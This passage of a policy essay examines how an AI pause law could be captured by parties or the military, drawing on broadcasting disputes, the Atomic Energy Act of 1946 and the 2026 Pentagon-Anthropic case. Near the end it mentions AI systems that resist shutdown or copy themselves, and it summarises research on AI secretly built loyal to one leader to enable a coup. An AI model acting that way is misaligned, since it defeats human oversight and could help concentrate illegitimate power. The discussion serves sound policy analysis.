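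The judge refused to also forbid informal threats, because ABC had not specified what those might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*). The injunction is preliminary, and Carr says the FCC will appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

### How a party could use permission to build AI

The Trump administration has already set political terms for AI models, but only for those the government buys. In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should keep out of a model's answers. A company can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. A company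 that breaks the terms may have to pay the cost of removing the model.

A lab that rejects these terms loses federal sales but can sell the same model to everyone else. If officials attached similar terms to a waiver from a pause, a lab that refused could not build its next model at all. In the inequality above, $V$ would be the entire value of that model and $c$ the cost of adjusting some political answers. Labs might make those adjustments without being asked. The changes would also be harder to notice than a comedian's disappearance from television, because it takes careful testing to show that a chatbot has become slightly more favourable to the president.

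The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, with early access to a new model, and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Early access can last up to 30 days, so if a lab planned to release a model the day after an election, one party could use it to write advertisements or analyse voters during the last month of the campaign. Nobody has produced evidence that this has happened, but the government is withholding the names of the trusted partners, so outsiders can't rule it out.

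A pause law could favour a party in at least four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Route | How it could work in a pause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | The president fills the agency with loyalists or leaves it without staff | Nixon's taped plans; a judge's finding that Carr followed Trump's lead |
| Waivers for donors | Labs that gave to the ruling party get permission more easily | A pattern in tariff exemptions, but nothing for AI |
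| Conditions on output | A lab changes its model's political answers to get a waiver | Promises in a broadcasting merger and terms for federal AI purchases, but no known case for AI releases |
| Timing | Officials end the pause, or approve a popular model, just before a vote | ABC's changes before the midterms, but nothing for AI |

In the second part of the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript, Nixon and his aides complained that Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax service, would not help them get Democrats' tax files. Nixon said Walters would be "finished" the day after the election and that he wanted new people throughout the government, including the departments' general counsels and personnel chiefs. Haldeman added that they could leave the posts empty. Under the Sanders-Casar superintelligence bill, empty posts would prolong the pause. A president who could also remove an agency's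 leaders would not have to wait for their terms to end.

But choosing loyal people doesn't always work. Nixon had appointed both Walters and Burch. Dean complained that people who seemed loyal were soon "captured" by the bureaucracy.

The best evidence on whether governments favour donors comes from trade. After Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, importers could apply for exemptions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Veljko Fotak and colleagues, examines some 7,000 applications. Companies that had given to Republican candidates were more likely to succeed, and those that had given to Democrats were less likely. Even if donors have better lawyers than other companies, that would not explain why those that gave to Democrats did worse.

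AI executives have made large donations too. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. In June 2026 the government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. This is consistent with favouring a donor, but OpenAI had also agreed to what officials asked, and no public evidence connects the donation to the treatment. A Democratic president could face the same suspicion, because Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, gave millions to help Kamala Harris in 2024.

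### Whether courts, rival parties and elections are enough

In the two broadcasting disputes, the Post kept its licences and ABC won in court, which gives some comfort to anyone who trusts the usual checks on a ruling party. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) quotes Gomez calling the FCC "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged".

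But the ruling for ABC came three weeks after the midterms, too late to put any candidate back on the air. Disney was partly responsible for the delay, since it waited almost four months after the FCC's order to sue. Courts can help only companies that are willing to sue, and in December 2024 Disney had paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump that many legal experts thought it could have won.

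A rival party is a much stronger check if it controls part of Congress. Democrats held both houses during Watergate, and a Senate investigation revealed that Nixon had been taping his conversations. In 2026 they were in the minority, so Raskin (2026), a Democratic congressman, could file an objection with the FCC to the ABC review but had no power to stop it. From January, Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

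Elections seem to restrain a president mainly until polling day. Haldeman thought it too risky to pull Democrats' tax files before the 1972 election, but was happy to let them complain afterwards, when Nixon could not run again. In 2026 the Republicans lost both houses of Congress despite the pressure on ABC, and Talarico won his seat. The Republicans' losses were probably not because of the FCC.

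These checks would protect an AI lab less well than a broadcaster. ABC's stations stayed on the air throughout, because a licence remains valid while the FCC considers its renewal. A lab that needed a waiver from a pause would have to stop work while it sued, and could fall behind a competitor that had given in to political pressure.

The lab might also have a weaker legal case. The Constitution clearly protects a comedian's jokes about the president, but courts have not settled whether it protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI. A lab that lost a waiver because of its model's political answers might not be able to use the argument that worked for ABC.

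## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the contest over military control

Armed forces can gain influence over a law before it passes, by helping to write it. In October 1945, two months after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress received a bill on atomic energy that War Department lawyers had drafted. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb opposed the bill. With the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy, though the armed forces regained some influence while lawmakers rewrote the text. The Act barred almost everyone outside the government from making the material for bombs. Although it was not a pause, Congress had to settle most of the questions that a pause law raises.

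### The War Department's bill

The drafting began before the public knew the bomb existed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up an Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise President Truman on the new weapon. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, wrote a draft bill, and the committee discussed it on 19 July, three days after the first atomic test.

Minutes of the Interim Committee (1945) show that the draft reserved four of the commission's nine seats for officers, two from the Army and two from the Navy. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted only civilians. Royall, a brigadier general, replied that the field was mostly military and that Congress would act faster if the commission's membership reflected this. The acting chairman, George Harrison, thought a military advisory board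 would be enough, provided the president could hand the whole field to the armed forces in a war or "threatened emergency". This clause would have let the president waive civilian control whenever he judged that an emergency threatened.

Two less conspicuous suggestions could have mattered as much as the seats. The committee wanted to pay commissioners by the day, so that they would not depend on a government salary and would be harder to pressure politically. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the bomb during the war, wanted the commission's administrator to follow general rules without seeking approval for each decision. Together, these suggestions would have given a full-time administrator day-to-day control, while nine part-time commissioners met occasionally.

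The bill that reached Congress on 3 October proposed a part-time commission and allowed serving military officers to sit on it and to hold the two full-time posts, administrator and deputy. American law had generally kept active officers out of civil posts since 1870, so the drafters had to write an exemption. The commissioners would serve indefinite terms, and the president would have only limited power to remove them. Accounts differ on whether the maximum prison term for breaking the secrecy rules was five years or ten.

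Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado sponsored the bill. Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly, and May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. Bush and Conant had privately opposed the military role in the bill they were now supporting. A fast schedule favours whoever wrote the draft, because opponents have little time to find the clause about officers or work out what a part-time commission implies.

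### The scientists' campaign

The hurry provoked a backlash among scientists. The physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey were among those who called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that scientists flooded May's committee with protests, and that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

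In November they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office in Washington and one secretary. Women's clubs, a trade union federation, veterans and the Farm Bureau joined the push for civilian control. May had already conceded a second day of hearings, on 18 October. Szilard and another physicist, Herbert Anderson, testified that day that the bill was so strict it would keep young scientists out of the field.

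Besides opposing military control, the campaigners pointed out that the bill told the commission to promote the general welfare but provided no way to enforce this. Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge, two of the project's main sites, warned that the commission could use its security rules to hide decisions that people wanted to criticise. Their warning about secrecy also applies to the AI review framework of August 2026, which the government has refused to publish.

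Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable. The scientists who opposed it also had a stake in the outcome, because they wanted to publish their work and choose their own research without the Army's permission. In Yandle's terms, they were Baptists who also stood to gain from the rule they wanted. Bush had a similar interest. He had told the Interim Committee that the bill should leave basic research to the universities, partly because it would otherwise conflict with his own plan for a national science foundation.

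Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, then won the chair of a special Senate committee. Its members spent much of November and December learning some physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced a rival bill with five full-time commissioners and no exemption for serving officers. It gave scientists much more freedom to share their research.

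McMahon presented the choice as one between civilian and military control. This made a complicated dispute easy to follow, but it was a simplification, since the May-Johnson bill had also provided for a commission with civilians on it. Truman accepted the framing. In a February 1946 letter published by the Truman Library, he told McMahon that the commission should consist "exclusively of civilians" working full time. He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. Groves opposed McMahon's bill. According to Atomic Archive, he complained that its security was weak and that it gave the military too small a presence. He also objected to requiring full-time commissioners, because he thought more eminent people would accept part-time work.

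### How the armed forces recovered ground

On 16 February 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, had defected and exposed a spy ring. Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session of his committee, where Groves revealed that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project.

Conservatives in Congress now demanded stricter secrecy, and the section of McMahon's bill called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The new section created a category of "restricted data" that covered almost everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power. Such data were secret unless the commission decided otherwise, even if a scientist with no government connection had discovered them. Anyone who disclosed them with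 intent to injure the United States could face death or life in prison if the jury recommended it. The scientists had defeated an earlier bill partly because of its secrecy penalties, which were far lighter than these.

A history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict information.

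Vandenberg proposed an amendment to give the armed forces a formal voice. His first version let a military board review any matter it considered relevant to the common defence and security, which could have meant nearly everything the commission did. After many people wrote to protest, he narrowed this to "military applications". The secretaries of war and the navy could assign as many officials as they chose to the resulting Military Liaison Committee. The Act let the committee challenge the civilian commissioners in four steps.

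1. The committee decides that a matter relates to military applications, such as the making of bombs or the supply of fissionable material for military research.
2. The commission has to consult the committee on that matter and keep it fully informed.
3. If the committee thinks the commission's action, or failure to act, conflicts with the armed forces' responsibilities, it can take the dispute to the two secretaries.
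4. If either secretary agrees, he can refer it to the president, whose decision is final.

The armed forces had no veto, but they decided for themselves which matters the procedure covered. NIH had a similar advantage during the pause on virus research, but the atomic commission could defend itself before the president, who outranked both sides. The Act gave the General Advisory Committee, nine civilians who advised the commission on science, no way to take a dispute to the president, so they could only state their objections to a decision.

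The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote on 1 June. In July the House voted to reserve a seat on the commission for a military officer. The final text omitted the reserved seat but required the director of the commission's Division of Military Application to be a member of the armed forces. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill as introduced, December 1945 | Act as signed, August 1946 |
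|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Nine part-time commissioners, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five full-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners, whom the president can remove only for cause |
| The military's role | Serving officers may be commissioners, administrator or deputy | No exemption for serving officers | Liaison committee with a route to the president; an officer heads the military division |
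| Secrecy | Strict rules set by the commission, with a maximum of five or ten years in prison | Wide freedom to share research | All "restricted data" secret by default; death penalty possible |
| Private ownership | Commission controls raw materials, plants and patents | Government owns all fissionable material | Government owns all fissionable material and nearly all plants that make it |

The evidence of military influence is unusually direct. Minutes record a general asking for military seats and giving his reasons, and the armed forces' lawyers wrote the first draft. It is harder to show that the final Act departed from its public purpose, because its first section makes "the common defense and security" the paramount objective. Groves's testimony helped bring about the stricter secrecy rules, but the spies were real, and senators of both parties had reason to want those rules anyway.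 Time's *The Congress* reported that the committee had already agreed that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, although scientists insisted there was no secret to guard.

### Thresholds, monopolies and the word "person"

One of the problems the Act dealt with, which the drafters of an AI pause will also face, was where to set the threshold for control. In July 1945 Conant had asked for a measurable limit below which university laboratories could experiment freely. Congress let private researchers own facilities that produced fissionable material as long as, in the commission's opinion, the facilities could not make enough for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". This ties the limit directly to the danger, whereas a limit of $10^{25}$ operations only measures the size of a training run. But it depends on the regulator's judgement, and judging how close a model is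 to causing a catastrophe would be much harder than calculating how much plutonium a reactor can make.

Congress also guarded against private monopolies. The commission could not grant exclusive licences for industrial uses of atomic energy, and it had to refuse any licence that might help to create a monopoly, or attach conditions to it after consulting the attorney general. Companies that had worked on the bomb could not profit from uranium claims on public land if they had learned of the deposits through the project. An AI law could similarly stop labs from exploiting what they learn while advising the government on its rules.

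The 1946 Act also bound the government, because it defined "person" to include the United States and its agencies, apart from the commission itself. The Army therefore could not make atomic weapons without the president's authorisation, which the Act expressly required. It is unclear whether the Sanders-Casar superintelligence bill would bind the government.

The Act contained something like a lifting condition. The commission could not exchange information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards against destructive uses were in place. Congress never made that declaration. The ban cut off Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and had a wartime agreement with the United States to share the results. The Senate had not seen the agreement, because Roosevelt had made it on his own authority.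 McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if senators had known of the agreement. Britain built its own bomb, and in 1958 Congress changed the law so that the two countries could share nuclear research again.

### What civilian control achieved

The new commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. Its first five members were a physicist, a lawyer who had run a public power company, a former financial regulator, a newspaper editor and Lewis Strauss, a banker who had become a rear admiral in the naval reserve. According to a history of the commission in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, the stockpile they inherited probably held enough parts for only seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

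Civilian control had its clearest effect on who held the weapons. Truman feared that the military might use them too soon, so the commission kept almost the entire stockpile while he was president. In July 1948 he rejected the secretary of defence's request to transfer it. But *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the armed forces gained custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onwards. Congress did not have to vote on this, because the Act already let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The armed forces still needed the president's authority to use the weapons. Civilian control of the bomb has survived in that sense, but it depends on the president's command of the armed forces rather than on the commission that the scientists fought for.

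The US stockpile also grew under the commission, from about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960 and a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The president set the annual production of fissionable material and had to approve the making of bombs at least once a year, so the commission was carrying out orders. It also lost its most important argument with the military, which was over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, its General Advisory Committee advised against a crash programme to build the bomb, and three of the five commissioners also opposed one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the weapon, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

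Blaming the Act for the arms race would be unfair, because the Soviet Union was building bombs too, and a commission of generals might have built even more or taken custody of them sooner. But civilians who run a weapons programme can also want more weapons. A pause law that replaced a defence agency with a civilian one would do little to restrain the armed forces if the president could order the civilian agency to supply them.

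Research benefited from the commission's national laboratories, where scientists worked on peaceful uses as well as weapons. Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission, and the committee's members had access to secrets that other lawmakers could not see. This gave Congress expertise, but it also left nearly all the oversight to a small group, most of them enthusiasts for atomic power.

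### The commission as promoter and regulator

The 1946 Act made little practical provision for a private nuclear industry. The Eisenhower administration wanted one, partly to show that the technology had peaceful uses. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and run reactors under licence, although the government continued to own the fuel for another decade. The new law kept the Military Liaison Committee and provided for hearings and judicial review of licensing decisions.

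The commission now had to both encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether the reactors were safe. Companies were reluctant at first because an accident could ruin them, so in 1957 Congress limited the total liability for one accident to $560 million and had the government cover $500 million of it.

A reactor near Detroit soon showed how the commission's two jobs could conflict. In June 1956 its safety advisers concluded that they had too little information to be confident that the planned Fermi reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld their report and granted a construction permit in August. Labour unions sued, but in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961) the Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two, because the commission would have to make a firmer finding of safety before the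 reactor could operate. Part of the reactor's fuel melted while it was operating in 1966, but no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

In the 1960s, more critics charged that the commission's rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak and that it favoured the industry. A federal appeals court held in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) that the commission had made a "mockery" of a new environmental law by planning to ignore environmental harm in its licensing hearings unless somebody raised it.

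In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, while a separate agency took over research, promotion and the weapons programme. This removed a conflict of interest that Congress had created 20 years earlier, but dozens of reactors were already running. The new regulator also began with much of the old commission's licensing staff.

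This record resembles capture, but the industry may not have caused it. Stigler expected industries to seek regulation that served them. Here the government was trying to create an industry, and the commission favoured reactors partly because Congress had told it to promote them. By the test used for the other cases, the conflict looks more like bad design than capture, at least in the early years. An AI pause faces a similar danger, because the Commerce Department already promotes American AI exports while its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models. If the same department also decided when a pause should end, its officials could favour the industry even without lobbying.

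### A state monopoly then, private labs now

The comparison with AI fails on the starting conditions. When the 1946 debate began, the government had already paid for the Manhattan Project and controlled its plants, its fissionable material and nearly all the relevant knowledge. Congress could therefore create a state monopoly mostly by transferring property from the Army to the commission. It promised "just compensation" to private owners of fissionable material, but they held little of it.

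Private companies own the frontier AI models and most of the data centres behind them. To copy the Act's system of government ownership, Congress would have to buy or seize some of the world's most valuable companies. A pause law would therefore almost certainly leave the models in private hands, and the labs would have far more to gain from its wording than any company did in 1946.

The armed forces are also in a different position. In 1945 the Army already ran the atomic program and fought to keep it, whereas the Pentagon is mainly a customer for AI. It doesn't need seats on a commission if it can get what it wants through contracts or a national security exemption, and both are harder to campaign against than a general in charge of atomic energy.

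The scientists' campaign would be hard to repeat as well. The people who understood the bomb best were mostly returning to universities and had no shares in a company that sold it, whereas many leading AI researchers own part of the lab they work for. These researchers can speak out against their employer's interest, and some have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, but Congress would have more reason to ask what each expert stands to gain from a particular clause.

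## Military exemptions in AI law and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A national security exemption in a pause law would let the armed forces keep developing frontier AI while everyone else had to stop. The European Union's main AI law already exempts military AI. The United States has no general AI law, so the argument there has been about contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models.

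### How an exemption could create a military monopoly

During a pause, researchers at civilian labs could not train new models, and many of the labs' chips would be used less. An exempt military programme could hire the researchers and rent the chips. Investors would probably shift their money to military work too, since a Pentagon contract would be the only lawful way for a company to work on frontier AI.

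This could speed up the military programme a great deal. Take the invented scale on which Lab A led with a score of 100, and suppose a military programme starts at 70 and gains 3 points a month with its own staff and equipment. If a pause holds every civilian lab still for 12 months, the programme finishes at 106, barely ahead. With the civilian labs' idle staff and chips, it might gain 8 points a month. It would then draw level with Lab A when

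$$70 + 8t = 100,$$

which is after less than four months, and finish the year at 166. Real transfers would be slower, because security clearances take months and some researchers would refuse to work for the military.

An exemption could also favour one company. A model that plans supply convoys can usually write software too, so a lab that trained a frontier model for the Pentagon could sell much the same model to the public once the pause ended. Its rivals would have spent the year barred from training frontier models. An exemption limited to work that government employees do themselves would help only the state, while one for any work with a military purpose would help contractors as well.

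### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor's systems as well as an army's. The article also leaves EU countries' powers over national security unchanged.

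The main limit on the EU AI Act's military exemption is that it covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act's preamble explains that a system sold for both military and civilian purposes has to comply, and so does a military system later used for ordinary policing. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public therefore can't escape the Act by also selling it to a defence ministry, though the Act doesn't restrict how the ministry uses its own military version.

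The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. EU governments added defence and national security in their joint position of December 2022. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 kept to military purposes, but the final deal retained the governments' broader wording. Campaign groups such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law objected that a government could avoid the Act's bans, including those on some kinds of facial recognition, by claiming a national security purpose.

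National governments helped write this exclusion and benefited from it, which looks like capture by the state. But they also had a legal reason for it, since the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member country. The US Congress would have no such legal reason to exempt the military from a pause, because the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces.

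### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic was already a trusted military supplier when the dispute began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or see how the Pentagon used its models, so it relied on the contract alone.

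In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either. Its spokesman, quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons "that operate without human involvement". The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a supplier could hold the Pentagon to these limits.

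On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

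Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Congress had created this power in 2010 for use against adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the Pentagon had described the danger in its instructions as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

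OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. These sound like Anthropic's limits, but the published wording on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen that limit by changing its policy. In early March, after criticism, the two sides added a clearer ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his company's place.

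The government kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called the company an unacceptable risk in a memo, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before making the model available outside the company. It later gave government partners access and discussed with several agencies how best to use it. According to press reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Mythos around mid-April. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then in court defending its claim that Anthropic could not be trusted.

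This cooperation weakens the claim that officials feared sabotage. It also suggests that Anthropic did not oppose military AI in general, since the company objected to two uses and was willing to help with many others.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
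|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation while the case continues |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

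In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's entire written case was a four-page memo, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people don't fully understand. The only remaining claim was that officials could not trust Anthropic, and the memo's main evidence for this was the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose any supplier but could not try to cripple a company for its opinions.

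The Washington court gave far more weight to the military's judgement. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also took seriously the prospect of an "overly constrained" model shutting down during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic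 met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The fear of a model failing in battle is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description also fits OpenAI's models. The Pentagon has a stronger argument about control. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

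On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott.

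The dispute shows what a lab risks by refusing the armed forces, although no pause law was at stake. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted it with worries. It was still able to refuse because it had many other customers and could keep building new models for them. Under a pause with a military exemption, a lab that refused the Pentagon's terms would have to give up frontier work altogether, so few labs would insist on limits.

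### What Congress has proposed for the military's own AI

The dispute persuaded some members of Congress to put limits like Anthropic's into law, where a defence secretary could not remove them by changing suppliers. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would essentially ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Under the draft, autonomous systems could apply lethal force only with "appropriate levels of human judgment". That standard resembles the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons, and the department would have a large say in what counts as appropriate.

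Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a stricter bill on 2 June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, would ban the Pentagon from letting AI choose nuclear targets or carry out a nuclear launch, with no exceptions. It would also ban using AI to track people in the United States, map their contacts or give them threat scores. This second ban would have exceptions for cyber defence, people who consent, and protection or counterintelligence work against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". The Pentagon could stretch the last exception most easily, because it would judge for itself whether a threat was specific and credible.

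S. 4656 would ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement, apart from narrow categories such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Unusually, the defence secretary would need Congress to approve a waiver for any other kind.

1. The secretary sends the two armed services committees a request, with a classified explanation of why weapons under closer human control could not do the job.
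2. If a committee has not acted on a resolution of approval within 20 days of its introduction, the resolution moves forward without the committee.
3. The Senate can debate it for no more than 10 hours, so opponents can't delay it indefinitely.
4. If Congress passes the resolution and it becomes law, the Pentagon may field that weapon for that mission for three years, and then has to ask again.

No official could grant such a waiver alone, as the head of the funding agency could during the pause on virus research. Other provisions of the same bill give the Pentagon more discretion. A senior Pentagon official would approve each new high-risk use of AI, and in extraordinary circumstances the department could notify Congress as late as 48 hours after the use began.

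Two House members from North Carolina filed very different amendments to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, would deny the Pentagon money to buy or develop AI systems that might resist shutdown, copy themselves or substantially improve themselves without human authorisation. It covers systems trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill.

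Of these proposals, Foushee's amendment comes closest to a pause on the military's own frontier development. But it would still allow a programme in which an officer approved each round of self-improvement. It would also let the secretary of defence decide which systems posed an "unacceptable risk to human control", and it would not limit lawful foreign intelligence work.

Pat Harrigan, a Republican, has an amendment to prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence. It would have the Pentagon assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to build such a system, exchange staff with leading labs, and consider secrecy rules based on those for nuclear "restricted data", a category that dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Harrigan is asking only for an assessment of the project. But if the amendment passed, and Congress later paused civilian AI and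 exempted the military, the Pentagon would already have a plan and contacts in the labs.

Sponsors put these texts forward as proposals in June. S. 4656 went to the Armed Services Committee. Members file many more amendments to the defence bill than reach a vote. Congress usually passes that bill in December, and any proposal it has not enacted by early January lapses.

The president has given the intelligence agencies a larger role. On 4 October, the Washington Examiner reported that Trump had announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton oversees those agencies, including the NSA, whose director already decides which models the government's voluntary reviews cover. If a pause law gave the new force a say over waivers or the lifting condition, officials who want powerful models for spying would help decide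 who else could build them. However, an intelligence chief has access to secret evidence about foreign AI programmes that a civilian regulator might lack.

### Whether a pause that spares the state is worse than none

AI researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause in some countries would send research to others, where less careful people would do it. Belrose also expects a pause to harm safety research, which depends on testing ideas on the newest models. A worldwide pause would avoid the first problem, but Belrose fears that a world government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

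Much of this also applies to a military exemption within one country. Frontier work would move to the exempt programme instead of abroad, and researchers who objected to working for the military would not move with it. Independent safety researchers would lose access to the newest models because those models would be secret.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, explains why such secrecy could be dangerous. Today, anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that can do their work would remove this obstacle, especially if the systems were loyal to one leader. That loyalty might be open, or a developer might build it in secretly. The paper also describes the danger of a small group having exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's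 at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

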